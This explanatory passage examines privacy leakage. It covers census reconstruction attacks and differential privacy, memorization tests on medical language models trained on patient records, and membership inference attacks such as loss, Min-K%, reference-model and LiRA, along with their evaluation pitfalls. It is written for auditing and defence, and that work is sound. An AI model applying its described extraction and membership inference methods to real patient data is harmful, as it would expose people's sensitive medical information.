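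Hullman's main point, as Ruggles describes it in *Response to Hullman's Blog Post*, is that reconstruction beats chance in blocks with fewer than ten people. Ruggles and Van Riper's own figures support this. In those blocks, the Bureau matched just over 20 percent of people exactly, while random guesses got age and sex right only 2.6 percent of the time. They emphasized that the Bureau was still wrong about nearly 80 percent of people, but most of those errors were in the exact year of age, which matters little to someone who wants to learn a neighbor's race.

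A later attack by another team generated many reconstructions and ranked records by how often they appeared, on the theory that frequent records were probably real. Sánchez, Jebreel and colleagues (2023) repeated the attack in *An Examination of the Alleged Privacy Threats of Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction* and found that the highest-ranked records were also the most common ones. Because many people shared these records, an attacker could be very confident that a record was real and still not be able to identify anyone from it. People with rare records went unnoticed, which shows how easily a test can miss those at risk.

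The Bureau's tables did expose some people, as it said, but critics were right that its headline figures showed little. Neither result settles how much accuracy the country should give up to protect those people.

### The 2020 budget

For the 2020 census, the Bureau added random noise to its counts and then adjusted them to be non-negative whole numbers that were consistent across geographic levels. It kept each state's total population exact. In 2010 it had also kept the total and voting-age populations of every block exact.

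The privacy budget, ε, rose as people complained about accuracy. According to Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer, the Bureau began with 4.5 and moved to 10.2. (Muralidhar and Ruggles give slightly different early values.) In 2021 it reached 19.61, reportedly split into 17.14 for data on persons and 2.47 for housing units. In 2022 it reached 39.907. In both years, δ was one in ten billion.

These values are very large for an exponent. Dwork had suggested values such as 0.1. At an ε of 19.61, one person's data could in principle make a result more than 300 million times as likely, so the formula guarantees almost nothing. Frank McSherry, who co-invented differential privacy, had called Apple's ε of 14 per day "relatively pointless".

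The published counts were so noisy because the privacy budget covers all the statistics together. Suppose an agency uses an ε of 20 on a single count, with the standard kind of noise. The average error is a twentieth of a person, and after rounding the count is nearly always exact. If the same budget is divided equally among 200 overlapping counts, each gets an ε of 0.1 and the average error is ten people. A release can therefore have a very weak overall privacy guarantee and still get the population of a small block badly wrong. The Bureau used another kind of noise and divided its budget unevenly, but the same principle applies.

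The noise added for differential privacy stopped the Bureau's own attack. Abowd and colleagues applied the 2020 census method, with its final settings, to the 2010 data and repeated the attack. Among people unlike their neighbors, the share of correct links fell from 95.2 to 21.8 percent, about what random guessing in proportion to the block's makeup achieves. The number of people correctly identified fell from 2.3 million to 147,000.

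This result is consistent with the weak guarantee because the formula gives an upper bound on leakage, while a test gives only a lower bound. The test covered a single attack that used 34 sets of tables, and a better attack might find more leakage.

The team also tested the older methods, swapping and suppression. When 5 percent of households were swapped, the attacker's inferences were still correct for 97.4 percent of the linked people in this group. Swapping 50 percent lowered that to 77.9 percent but made most statistics far less accurate than they were under the 2020 method. Suppression under the 1980 census rules would have removed up to 87.7 percent of the block tables used to draw voting districts. These comparisons make a reasonable case for noise if the Bureau had to stop this attack and still publish data for every block. Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer questioned that condition.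 They had complained that the Bureau compared noise with a 2010 method that kept every block's population exact, which makes any method easier to attack.

### Small places, voting districts and the Alabama lawsuit

Some of the 2020 results were absurd. Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer cite a Chicago block that consists entirely of a bend in the river, where the census reported 13 adults and one child. Noise can add people to an empty block but can't remove any, because negative counts are not allowed. They also cite an analysis of New York State in which 6.1 percent of blocks had people living in households but no occupied homes, and another 0.8 percent had occupied homes with nobody in them. The Bureau had not kept its tables of people consistent with its tables of housing.

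The Bureau advised users not to rely on figures for single blocks. Adding blocks together helps because some of the random errors cancel, though it helps much less for a village than for a large district. This is one reason the effect on voting districts is harder to judge. Abowd and colleagues cite a Bureau study that found the data fit for drawing districts and for checking them under the Voting Rights Act, and an outside study that found the method about as useful as swapping. Muralidhar and Ruggles cite other research that found block counts of minorities quite inaccurate.

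Alabama sued the Department of Commerce, the Bureau's parent department, with the support of 16 other states. It argued that the noisy data would be unfit for redistricting and would unconstitutionally dilute some people's votes. Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer report that the judges rejected the suit because Alabama could not prove any harm until the data came out. By their account, the ruling did not depend on whether the simulated attack was convincing.

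The case made the evidence easier to examine. According to Ruggles and Van Riper, the Bureau had documented its attack only in tweets and slides until April 2021. It had announced the switch to differential privacy in September 2017, so outsiders waited more than three years for the details behind that decision. The Bureau has since published the code and enough data for anyone to repeat the reconstruction.

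### The 2026 ban on noise

On June 4, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered the Census Bureau to stop using noise. The department's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), which also applies to the Bureau of Economic Analysis, states that "Noise infusion shall not be used for any statistical product." It makes coarsening the preferred method, which means publishing less detail through rounding, ranges or larger groups. It allows suppression only as a last resort, when the law prohibits coarsening or when coarsening would substantially defeat a product's accuracy or usefulness.

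The order makes accurate and objective information the department's primary goal, and there is a real argument for doing so. A table can truthfully, if vaguely, report that a village with 12 children has between 10 and 20. If noise turns the 12 into 19, the table gives an exact count that is false, and a reader who sees only that number cannot tell that it is wrong.

The ban extends beyond differential privacy. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) classifies swapping and synthetic data as noise, so the Bureau cannot return to its 2010 method either. Johnson and Bowen, in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, compare the result to the standards of the 1980 census. The legal duty of confidentiality still fully applies.

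Coarsening can protect people, but it may have to go further than it did in the 2010 tables, which already put most adults into age groups. The attack worked on them anyway. In NPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), Abowd said that the ban would "reduce the level of detail drastically" in the 2030 redistricting data and that most mapmakers would probably find the data unusable.

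Coarse figures can also produce less accurate totals than noisy ones. If an agency rounds the counts for fifty hamlets of four residents each to the nearest ten, every count becomes zero, and so does the total, which should be 200. If it instead adds random noise that moves each count up or down by an average of two people, the individual figures are unreliable, but their sum falls within 20 of the truth about two times in three. The agency could publish the total separately, but it cannot anticipate every group of hamlets that someone might want to add up.

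Five associations of data users and researchers objected to the order within two weeks. Their *Statement on Commerce's Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), which the Population Association of America posted, predicts less privacy, less usable data, or both. The order also overrides the statistical agencies' technical judgment about how to protect their data. *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026), from the Georgetown Center for Children and Families, calls this unprecedented as far as the center's staff know. The Association of Public Data Users worries most about rural areas. Its *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products”* (2026) gives the example of Kansas, where 33 counties have fewer than 4,000 inhabitants, and adds that even critics of the 2020 method have expressed deep concern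 about the ban.

The ban's first major disruption was to the American Community Survey, the Bureau's yearly survey of income, housing, health insurance and other topics. The Bureau had earlier decided against using differential privacy for this survey, but the ban still affects it because it also covers the older random methods. *Federal Policy Will Limit the Public Data Available to NC Communities* (Quinterno, 2026) reported on September 1 that the Bureau had indefinitely delayed the survey's one-year data for 2025.

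*Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (Hart, 2026) reports that Bureau leaders said at a statistics conference on August 2 that they were not discontinuing any data products. But they also conceded that the rule would make it impossible to publish some data, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*. The Bureau plans to finish changing the survey's methods by 2029 and to release trial data for the 2030 census in mid-2027. People will then be able to see how much detail coarsening removes.

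### Applying this to a medical model

Suppose Nora's family practice has 2,000 patients, 29 of whom have HIV. An attacker who guesses "no HIV" for everyone is right 98.55 percent of the time. A model that revealed every patient's status would raise the attacker's accuracy to 100 percent. An audit that reported only average accuracy would show a gain of less than 1.5 percentage points, even though the model had exposed all 29 patients with HIV.

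An audit therefore needs a baseline, either a simple guess like this one or a comparison with patients kept out of training, as in Ronaghi and colleagues' test. The auditor should also report results separately for the patients whom the simple guess gets wrong. The auditor should choose such groups before running the attack, because among enough small groups, one will appear to show leakage by chance.

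The census dispute also shows that it matters who sets the privacy budget, ε. Data users could examine trial tables and complain about errors, and the Bureau raised ε several times. The people whose answers were at risk had no comparable way to see how a higher ε affected them. A hospital or company that trains a medical model faces similar pressure, since its staff will notice a drop in diagnostic accuracy long before they notice a leak. An audit report should state who chose the budget and whether they chose it before or after seeing the accuracy results.

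Protecting patients without adding noise still means losing information. For Stibbe and colleagues' model, software converted blood counts into deciles, which are less precise, and a doctor may need the exact value. A developer could also delete unusual occupations and family events from clinical notes, or leave out patients with rare diseases. These steps would protect Nora, but the model might work less well for patients like her.

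## How much of their training records do medical models reproduce?

Auditors usually measure reproduction by giving a model the start of a training record and checking whether it supplies the rest. An auditor might enter the first 50 tokens of Nora's March note, let the model write up to 500 more, and compare the output with her chart. The auditor counts a match if the two share 30 consecutive tokens, or roughly twenty words. A stricter test requires 50 tokens. The match rate is the share of tested records that produce a match.

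People seldom write the same twenty words by accident, so a long match usually means copying. This is less reliable in medical notes, because thousands of them contain the same stock sentences.

The test suits models that write from left to right, as today's chatbots do. Older clinical models often used BERT, which learns to fill in blanks. *Exploring prompts to elicit memorization in masked language model-based named entity recognition* explains that the test does not work on a fine-tuned BERT model because fine-tuning replaces the part that outputs words with one that outputs labels. Before fine-tuning, BERT can generate only low-quality text.

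According to Tonekaboni and colleagues, Lehman and colleagues found in *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?* (2021) that basic probes did not reveal sensitive data, but noted that more advanced attacks might. This early result is reassuring, but it is weak evidence about models that write fluently.

### Why a single continuation misses leaks

Auditors often use greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step. This makes the test easy to repeat, but it produces only one continuation per prompt. Suppose the prompt ends with "broke her wrist falling off", and the model gives "a ladder" a probability of 40 percent and "the stage" 30 percent. If the training record says "the stage", the auditor records no leak, because greedy decoding always produces "a ladder".

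A greedy test, which always picks the most probable next token, may score a record as zero even though an attacker could extract it by repeated sampling. The attacker lets the software choose each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, and tries hundreds of times. If each try has a probability p of producing the true passage, the chance of seeing it at least once in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.01 and n = 500, that is 99.3 percent.

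Li and colleagues used greedy decoding by default, but also tried more random settings on one medical model, Meditron-7B, where the match rate hardly changed. On average, one random continuation therefore reveals about as much as a greedy one, but this does not show how many extra passages an attacker would collect in 500 tries. Repeated sampling also produces more lucky guesses, which makes a comparison group more important.

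Exact matching also misses near copies. When Li and colleagues used measures that allow small changes in wording, they found up to twice as many possible cases.

Near copies in the training data also make memorization more likely. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, found that a slightly altered duplicate can contribute up to 0.8 times as much to memorization as an exact one. The effect depended mostly on shared wording and much less on shared meaning. A clinician creates such a duplicate by copying a sentence into Nora's next note and changing the date.

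### Hospital notes and public guidelines

Me-LLaMA's developers built it by further pretraining Llama 2, a general-purpose model, on data that included MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the hospital database MIMIC-IV. When Li and colleagues entered 50 tokens from MIMIC-III notes, Me-LLaMA produced a 30-token match for 15.32 percent of them, compared with 0.10 percent for Llama 2. For 50-token matches, the rates were 5.41 percent for Me-LLaMA and 0.02 percent for Llama 2.

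The team compared a 13-billion-parameter version of Me-LLaMA with a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Larger models tend to memorize more, but size could hardly explain a 150-fold difference, so training on the notes must account for nearly all of it.

It is less clear how much of the 15.32 percent is specific to individual patients. Me-LLaMA also learned the standard phrases of hospital notes, which were much rarer in Llama 2's training data. A comparison with notes from the same hospital that were not in Me-LLaMA's training data would separate patient-specific text from these standard phrases. MIMIC-III is de-identified, so the matches should not include patients' names.

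Boilerplate can account for much of such a score. The team read 800 passages in which Meditron-7B reproduced at least 50 tokens of its training text. Of the 400 that came from clinical guidelines, 192 were the same disclaimer from the medical website WikiDoc. The main paper gives no similar breakdown for Me-LLaMA and the hospital notes.

The match rate also varied greatly between kinds of text. Meditron-7B matched 10.48 percent of the guidelines but only 0.25 percent of full-text research articles. The 70-billion-parameter version matched 21.78 percent of the guidelines. Most of Meditron-7B's matches appeared in the first 100 tokens it generated, so limiting the length of its answers would prevent few of them.

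Later fine-tuning removed little of this material. Meditron-7B's rate of 50-token matches on the guidelines fell only from 8.85 to 7.90 percent after it was fine-tuned on medical exam questions. The paper reports that up to 87 percent of memorized content persists. This figure is the share of guideline passages that both the original and fine-tuned models reproduced, out of all those that either reproduced, with 500-token prompts. For research abstracts, this overlap ranged from 50 to 76 percent, depending on prompt length.

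These were public documents, so the result does not directly show what happens to patient notes. Still, a hospital that receives a model trained on another hospital's notes should not assume that its own fine-tuning will erase them.

### Ten thousand Yale patients

In their most realistic experiment, Li and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 10,000 Yale inpatient records to suggest diagnoses. The patients had come to an emergency department between 2014 and 2024 and were then admitted. Each record contained an account of the current illness, its date, laboratory results and a list of diagnoses.

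Fine-tuning made the models more useful. Llama-3-Instruct-8B's first suggestion was correct for 48.6 percent of test patients before fine-tuning and 54.8 percent afterwards. The gains were larger in some specialties, such as nephrology, where one model improved by 12.6 percentage points.

It also made the model reproduce more of the records. The table gives the percentage of records with a match:

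| Prompt length, in tokens | 30-token match, before | 30-token match, after | 50-token match, before | 50-token match, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.00 | 2.29 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 3.89 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| 200 | 0.69 | 17.26 | 0.13 | 1.66 |
| 300 | 4.17 | 23.82 | 0.77 | 4.79 |
| 500 | 7.24 | 28.17 | 1.63 | 5.47 |

Med-Llama-3-8B, which already had medical training, reproduced slightly more. After fine-tuning, its 30-token rate was 4.63 percent with the shortest prompts and 30.52 percent with the longest.

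The "before" columns show that the model matched 7.24 percent of these records with 500-token prompts before it had trained on them. Some of those matches are probably template text, and others may be phrases that occur in the prompt and again later in the record. At least a quarter of the 28.17 percent can therefore be explained without memorization of Yale patients.

The remaining 21 percentage points are an upper estimate of what the model memorized about individuals, at least for this test with greedy decoding, because fine-tuning also taught the model how Yale's doctors write. If every chest X-ray report at a hospital ends with the same two sentences, the model will reproduce them for patients it has never seen. The team had set aside thousands of other Yale records for validation and testing. Running the same prompts on those would have shown how much of the increase came from learning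 the doctors' writing style, but the main results compare the fine-tuned model only with the untuned one.

An attacker would also need to know a lot about the patient's record to write the longest prompts. The Yale records average about 825 tokens, so a 500-token prompt contains more than half of a typical record. The 2.29 percent rate is more relevant for an attacker who has only the opening lines. That is still about 230 of 10,000 patients, and it counts only one attempt per patient.

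### The 3,192 identifiers

Li and colleagues also searched for identifying details in 10,000 outputs of the fine-tuned Llama model, one for each training record. They used detection software and then checked every item by hand against the patient's record. They confirmed 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations, for a total of 3,192 items.

This does not mean that the model exposed 3,192 patients, or even recalled 3,192 details. The main paper does not give the length of the prompts in this part of the study or mention excluding items that were already in the prompt. An account of a patient's illness usually opens with age and sex, as in "The patient is a 90-year-old female", and the team included the date in the model's input. If a detail was in the prompt, the model could have repeated it. Checking the output against the whole record does not rule this out, because the prompt comes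 from the same record.

The 901 names also need careful interpretation, because the team's definition covers clinicians as well as patients. Its invented example of a leaked name is a doctor who signed an X-ray report. A radiologist's name may appear in thousands of records, so a model can learn it without memorizing any one patient's record. The paper does not state how many of the names belonged to patients. It also gives no count for the untuned model, which would have helped show how many items came from the prompt.

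The team then randomly chose 200 of the outputs that overlapped noticeably with the original record and read them more closely. They found 30 identifiers that the software had missed, but 23 of these were the patient's sex, which is not on HIPAA's Safe Harbor list of identifiers.

They also found 98 other items that they considered sensitive:

| Type of detail | Items |
|---|---|
| Which relative or other person gave the medical history | 32 |
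| Laboratory or clinical findings | 29 |
| History of alcohol, drug or other abuse | 19 |
| Medications | 7 |
| Hospital names | 5 |
| Hospital locations | 3 |
| Family trauma | 2 |
| Physician names | 1 |

Linking one of the 19 histories of abuse to a patient could do serious harm, but linking "The daughter provided medical history" to one usually would not. The team selected outputs that resembled the originals, so these counts are not a sound basis for estimating totals across all 10,000 records.

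The team deliberately left names and dates in the training records to see what the model would memorize. The counts therefore do not estimate how much a model would memorize if a hospital removed identifiers before training.

Despite these problems, the study is good evidence that ordinary fine-tuning makes a model reproduce clinical text. The match rates support that conclusion better than the count of identifiers because they include a comparison with the untuned model.

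### Memorization before peak accuracy

Developers may not be able to stop training after a model has learned to diagnose but before it memorizes much. In Li and colleagues' results for Med-Llama-3, memorization rose by the third or fourth epoch (a full pass through the training data), but diagnostic accuracy did not peak until the seventh. Stopping at the fourth epoch would have lost some accuracy and still left memorized text in the model.

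Training for too long can make a model reproduce much more of its training data. The released version of PMC-LLaMA, which its developers had fine-tuned on medical exam questions, produced 30-token matches for 18.20 percent of one question set. The rate was 3.00 percent when Li and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model. They suspect that the developers overtrained the released version. It also repeated itself and invented facts, so the extra memorization brought no obvious benefit.

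### Six tests for a model of coded records

Two patients with routine blood tests may share long stretches of codes, so an auditor cannot simply count identical runs in coded records. Tonekaboni and colleagues therefore designed six tests, T1 to T6, and tried them on EHRMamba2, a model trained on MIMIC-IV.

T1 compares the next 100 codes that the model generates with the patient's real ones. It penalizes events at the wrong time and treats two similar antibiotics as closer than an antibiotic and a painkiller. Among 3,000 patients from the training data, the model came closer to the real sequence when the prompt contained more of the record. But the closest matches were for short records full of common laboratory tests, usually with normal values, which a model can guess for almost anybody.

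T2 looks for diagnoses that could do harm if revealed. The team chose three groups: infectious diseases such as HIV and hepatitis, substance abuse, and mental illness. They removed codes directly related to the diagnosis from the prompt and generated many continuations for each patient. They flagged a patient if the diagnosis appeared in more than 30 percent of the continuations.

The table shows the results. The AUC here is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with the diagnosis than to a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

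| Diagnosis group | Patients who have it | AUC, age only | AUC, 50 codes | Patients flagged, 50 codes | Flags that were correct | Cases found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | 4.7% | 0.548 | 0.742 | 23 | 41% | 1.8% |
| Substance abuse | 6.7% | 0.622 | 0.751 | 162 | 58% | 8.4% |
| Mental illness | 6.0% | 0.604 | 0.724 | 202 | 72% | 11.4% |

The model flagged nobody when given only the patient's age, but with ten codes it flagged 6 patients for infectious disease, 49 for substance abuse and 8 for mental illness. An outsider who knew little about a patient would therefore have learned almost nothing from this test.

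MIT News summarizes the finding by saying that leaks are more likely when the attacker knows more about the patient. The numbers fit this summary, but Stibbe and colleagues' model also predicted better with longer histories, even for patients it had never seen. The table does not include patients outside the training data for comparison, so it cannot show whether the results reflect memorization or inference.

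Tonekaboni and colleagues examined individual cases to distinguish memorization from medical inference. One flagged patient had a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell, and the model predicted HIV. The team reasonably treats this as inference.

Another patient was a 48-year-old with a history of falls and a short emergency department visit. The model predicted alcohol abuse in 31 percent of its continuations, just above the 30 percent threshold. Tonekaboni and colleagues found this suspicious because they saw no relevant clue in the prompt. But alcohol is a common cause of falls, and a doctor might well ask about it. The case is worth investigating further, but it is weak evidence of memorization.

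### Two tests that found almost nothing

T3 examines embeddings, the lists of numbers the model uses internally to represent a patient's history. Tonekaboni and colleagues trained a separate classifier to predict the same sensitive diagnoses from these numbers. Its AUC stayed between 0.50 and 0.57, even when the classifier could learn from part of the model's own training data. They concluded that the model passed.

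This result is less reassuring than it looks, because a better classifier might have done better. When the team let the same model generate continuations from 50 codes in T2, its AUC for these diagnoses was above 0.72, so the model must have contained predictive information that the classifier failed to find. Many of the classifier's AUCs were exactly 0.500, which is what a classifier gets if it gives everyone the same score.

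The team checked that T3 can work by building a toy model that stored a secret in one particular number of its embedding. The classifier reached an AUC of 0.934 after training on a fifth of the data, but a real model is unlikely to store a diagnosis in a single number.

T4, a membership inference attack, compared scores for 10,000 records from inside and outside the training data, using 1,024 tokens of each record. Training records scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. Unlike T1 and T2, T4 had a proper comparison group, so it is better evidence that EHRMamba2 leaked little, although it covers only one kind of attack.

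### Does changing a patient's age expose memorization?

The T5 test is meant to determine whether a suspicious prediction comes from one patient's record. The auditor changes a personal detail in the prompt and leaves the rest alone. If the sensitive diagnosis disappears from the prediction, the auditor infers that the diagnosis came from that patient's record. EHRMamba2 takes age as its only demographic detail, so the test changed age.

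Suppose a model predicts HIV for Nora in 40 percent of its continuations when the prompt gives her age as 52, but in only 5 percent when it gives 51 or 53. There is no medical reason for such a spike, so memorization is a good explanation. If the prediction instead becomes gradually less common as the age in the prompt rises, and is rare by 80, the model may simply have learned that HIV is less common among older patients.

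The published examples look more like ordinary age effects than memorization. One patient had hepatitis C and another had a diagnosis of alcohol abuse. Predictions were similar for nearby ages, and the probability of alcohol abuse fell for older patients. Tonekaboni and colleagues describe this fall as an age-dependent pattern that the model had learned. But they also write that a large shift after a small change in age "indicates that the model has memorized individual-specific information", and they don't define a boundary between such memorization and a learned age pattern. In an appendix, they reverse this interpretation and treat a prediction that persists after the change in age as a sign of memorization.

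The test can also miss memorization. If a model has memorized Nora's record and can identify it from an unusual sequence of fractures and drugs, it may keep predicting HIV whatever age the auditor enters. Her record would then pass T5.

The team also tried T5 on artificial data. They built a model that always generated the rare digit 9 after a sequence that began with 0 and 1. When they changed the 0, the share of sequences with a 9 fell from 100 percent to about 2.5 percent. This shows that the test works when the auditor changes the detail that triggers the memorized output, but in a real audit nobody knows in advance which detail that is.

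T5 is therefore useful for choosing cases to investigate, but it does not distinguish memorization from legitimate age effects. To tell them apart, the auditor needs to see how predictions change with age for similar patients outside the training data. Better still, the developer could train a second model without the patient's record. If its predictions change with age in the same way, the pattern came from other people's records.

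### Patients with rare diagnoses

In T6, the team looked for diagnosis and procedure codes that appeared only once in the training data. They prompted the model with the patient's age and the code, then checked whether it generated one of the sensitive diagnoses.

The codes for dependence on sedatives or similar drugs and for a mild manic episode without psychotic symptoms gave worrying results. But the first is a form of substance dependence and the second is a mental illness, so the prompt had already disclosed the kind of diagnosis the test was looking for. Tonekaboni and colleagues acknowledge that these codes "strongly indicate the sensitive attribute under test". They still consider the results a concern and would count them as memorization if general statistical patterns could not explain them, but such patterns are the obvious explanation here.

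The team also repeated its tests on patients aged 85 and over, who make up about 5 percent of the dataset. T2 flagged none of them for any diagnosis, even with 50 codes. However, the model's AUC for this group was close to 0.5 throughout, so it predicted these diagnoses only about as well as chance. It could still have memorized a few individuals without changing the AUC much.

Across the six tests, the team found no clear case in which EHRMamba2 had memorized a patient's data, though the tests without a comparison group could not have established memorization. Part of the contrast with the Yale study comes from the difference between codes and text, but the two teams also used different models, training methods and definitions of a leak, so their results do not show that models trained on codes are generally safer.

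### Medical images

Some developers train models to generate synthetic medical images, such as scans, which researchers hope to share freely in place of real patients' images. Copying is a particular problem for these models because a hospital that shares a copied scan has published a real patient's image.

A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it in steps until an image appears. An unconditional model does this without a prompt, so an attacker doesn't need any part of a patient's record and can generate thousands of images in the hope that some are copies of training images. An auditor who has the training images can search them for close matches, but an outsider has to guess which generated images are copies.

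Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues found in *Unconditional latent diffusion models memorize patient imaging data* (2025) that latent diffusion models, which work on a compressed form of the image, memorized more patient data than autoencoders and generative adversarial networks, two older types of generator. The latent diffusion models also made better images, so a developer who chooses a generator by image quality alone may pick the type most likely to copy patients' images.

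Memorization fell when the team used smaller models, larger datasets or augmentation (varying the training images, for example by rotating them). Overtraining increased it, as Li and colleagues suspected had happened with PMC-LLaMA. Larger datasets are the most attractive remedy because they need not reduce image quality, but a hospital may have only a few hundred scans of a rare disease.

In *Rare, Distinctive, Memorized*, Parampottupadam, Sav and colleagues made the kind of comparison that T5 lacks. They fine-tuned medical foundation models on images with and without a particular test image (a canary), keeping everything else the same. They then compared the two models' loss on the canary, which measures how badly a model performs on it. If the model trained on the canary had a lower loss, the difference must come from that image or from chance variation between training runs.

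Every combination of model type and dataset tested showed memorization. The evidence is a difference in loss, which indicates memorization but does not show that anyone can get a model to reproduce the image. The rarest class of images was not the most memorized, so auditors who look for the patients at greatest risk by counting how often a diagnosis occurs, as in T6, may miss some of them.

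## How well can an outsider tell whose records were used?

Membership inference relies on a model's tendency to predict its training records better than similar records from elsewhere. The attacker scores how well the model predicts a record they already have, such as Nora's March note. If the score passes a threshold, the attacker concludes that the note is a member, meaning it was in the training data. But a model also predicts some notes well because they are full of stock phrases.

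### From one model to many

The simplest attack uses the loss, which is the average surprise per token. For a note x of T tokens,

L(x) = −(1/T) × Σ log p(xₜ | all earlier tokens).

If the model gives "stage" a probability of 30 percent, that token adds 1.20 to the sum. At 1 percent, it adds 4.61. A low loss suggests that a note was in the training data, but the note may also just be routine. For example, training might lower the loss on Nora's note from 3.1 to 2.4, while a note from another hospital that was not in the training data and reads "lungs clear, no acute distress" might have a loss of 0.8. The attack would then flag the other hospital's note before Nora's.

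Min-K% uses only the least likely tokens, for example the lowest 20 percent. In Nora's note, these would include "stage" and "wedding" but not "the" or "patient". An unseen note usually contains several words to which the model gives very low probability, and training on the note raises those probabilities. A refinement called Min-K%++ also corrects for how widely the model's probabilities are spread across possible tokens at each position.

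A better correction uses a reference model, a similar model that did not train on the records. The attacker subtracts the audited model's loss from the reference model's. If the reference model has a loss of 3.1 on Nora's note and 0.9 on the routine one, the differences are 0.7 and 0.1, so Nora's note now stands out. For a fine-tuned model, the obvious reference is the public model the developer started from.

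One reference model shows how hard a note is, but not how much its loss would vary between training runs. The likelihood-ratio attack, known as LiRA, measures this by training many comparison models, some with the note and some without it. Suppose Nora's note has a loss of about 2.4 in the models that trained on it and about 2.9 in the others, with a standard deviation of 0.15 in both groups. If the target model's loss is 2.45, the attacker calculates

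Λ = p(2.45 | note included) / p(2.45 | note left out).

If the distributions are bell-shaped, Λ is about 85, which is strong evidence that the developer used the note. Because each note gets its own comparison, routine notes cause fewer false alarms.

Besides the record itself, the attacks have different requirements:

| Attack | Access to the model | What else the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Probability of each token in the record | Some known non-members, to set a threshold |
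| Min-K% | The same; Min-K%++ needs the probabilities of all possible tokens | The same |
| Reference model | Probability of each token | A comparable model that did not train on the records |
| Likelihood ratio | Probability of each token | Data like the training data, details of how the developer trained the model, and enough computing power to train many models |
| Text overlap | Generated text only | Many queries per record |

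*A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) lists access to many comparison models and knowledge of training details as LiRA's main assumptions. Few outsiders could meet them, but a developer auditing its own model can. The text-overlap method, from *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025), gives the model the start of a record, collects several continuations and counts how many short word sequences they share with the real ending.

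### What the AUC hides

Researchers often summarize an attack by its AUC, the chance that the attack scores a random member above a random non-member. This average can hide a few patients who are completely exposed.

Two hypothetical attacks are each run on 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members. The narrow attack identifies 50 members with certainty and scores everyone else at random, so its AUC is only 0.5025. The broad attack raises every member's score slightly and has an AUC of 0.60. The table shows how many members each attack identifies as the attacker's threshold becomes stricter.

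| False-positive rate | Non-members wrongly flagged | Members caught, narrow attack | Members caught, broad attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 150 | 245 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 60 | 31 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 51 | 4 |

At the strictest threshold, 51 of the 52 people the narrow attack flags are members, so an attacker could be nearly sure about each of them. The attack nevertheless looks harmless by AUC. The true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, such as 1 or 0.1 percent, shows the danger much better. The broad attack still has the higher true-positive rate at 1 percent, so an auditor should report results at more than one threshold.

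Testing at a very low false-positive rate requires many non-members, which are records that were not used in training. With 1,000 non-members, a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent allows only one mistake, so a single unusual record can change the result.

Researchers also usually test on equal numbers of members and non-members, which makes an attack look more precise than it would be when members are rare. Suppose a hospital trained a model on 1,000 of a town's 100,000 residents, and an attack flags 4.2 percent of members and 1 percent of non-members. That is 42 members and 990 non-members, so only about 4 percent of the people flagged are members. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that, for models that generalize well, LiRA's precision fell from near-perfect to much lower levels once the test reflected how rare members are and set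 thresholds using the comparison models. It recommends using LiRA to rank records by risk, rather than to pick out a few supposedly certain members in a single run.

### Telling the groups apart without the model

An attack can also score well for reasons unrelated to the model. Suppose a hospital trains on admissions from 2019 to 2023, and an auditor uses admissions from 2024 as non-members. The newer notes mention new drugs and follow a new template, so an attack could use those differences to separate the two groups. Similarly, if the members came from cardiology and the non-members from maternity, the words "ejection fraction" and "gestation" would separate most of them.

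*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) showed how common this mistake was in research on general models. Its "blind" attacks, which never query the model, beat the best published attacks on all eight test sets it examined.

One of those test sets, WikiMIA, takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events after the start of 2023. The best published attack caught 43.2 percent of members at a 5 percent false-positive rate. A program that only looked for dates in the text caught 52.3 percent, and a classifier that counted words caught 94.7 percent. Maricato (2026), in *Leak It*, confirmed that word counts can separate WikiMIA's members from its non-members, with a classifier that reached an AUC of 0.97.

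Narrowing the time gap helps but may not remove the difference. In a comparison of scientific papers from February and March 2023, the March papers were about 25 times more likely to contain "GPT-4" or a formatting command from one conference's paper template. Matching the groups on average is not enough either. One test set of captioned images had carefully matched members and non-members, but Das and colleagues still identified 8.9 percent of members at 1 percent false positives by looking for rare words and characters, without using the model. The best attack that used the model had identified 2.5 percent.

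Mireshghallah, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Masked Language Models Using Membership Inference Attacks*, attacked versions of ClinicalBERT, which was trained on hospital notes from MIMIC-III. The loss attack had an AUC of 0.662 when the non-members were other MIMIC-III notes, and 0.812 when they came from i2b2, another collection of medical notes. The model and the members were the same in both tests, so the increase reflects the change in non-members rather than extra memorization.

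A mismatch between members and non-members can also hide a leak. In one version of ClinicalBERT, every training passage began with the patient's name, but the non-member passages had no names. Names are hard to predict, so they raised the members' loss, and the AUC of the loss attack fell to 0.561. An attack that used a reference model for comparison reached 0.960, but anyone could separate the two groups by checking for a name, so that figure is not clean evidence of memorization.

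The remedy is to divide the records at random before training. *SoK* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) recommends this, along with planting unique random sequences in the training data. It also warns that texts in the two groups may overlap. In medicine, an auditor should therefore divide by patient instead of by note. Dividing Nora's fourteen notes at random would put copied passages in both groups and make real leakage harder to detect.

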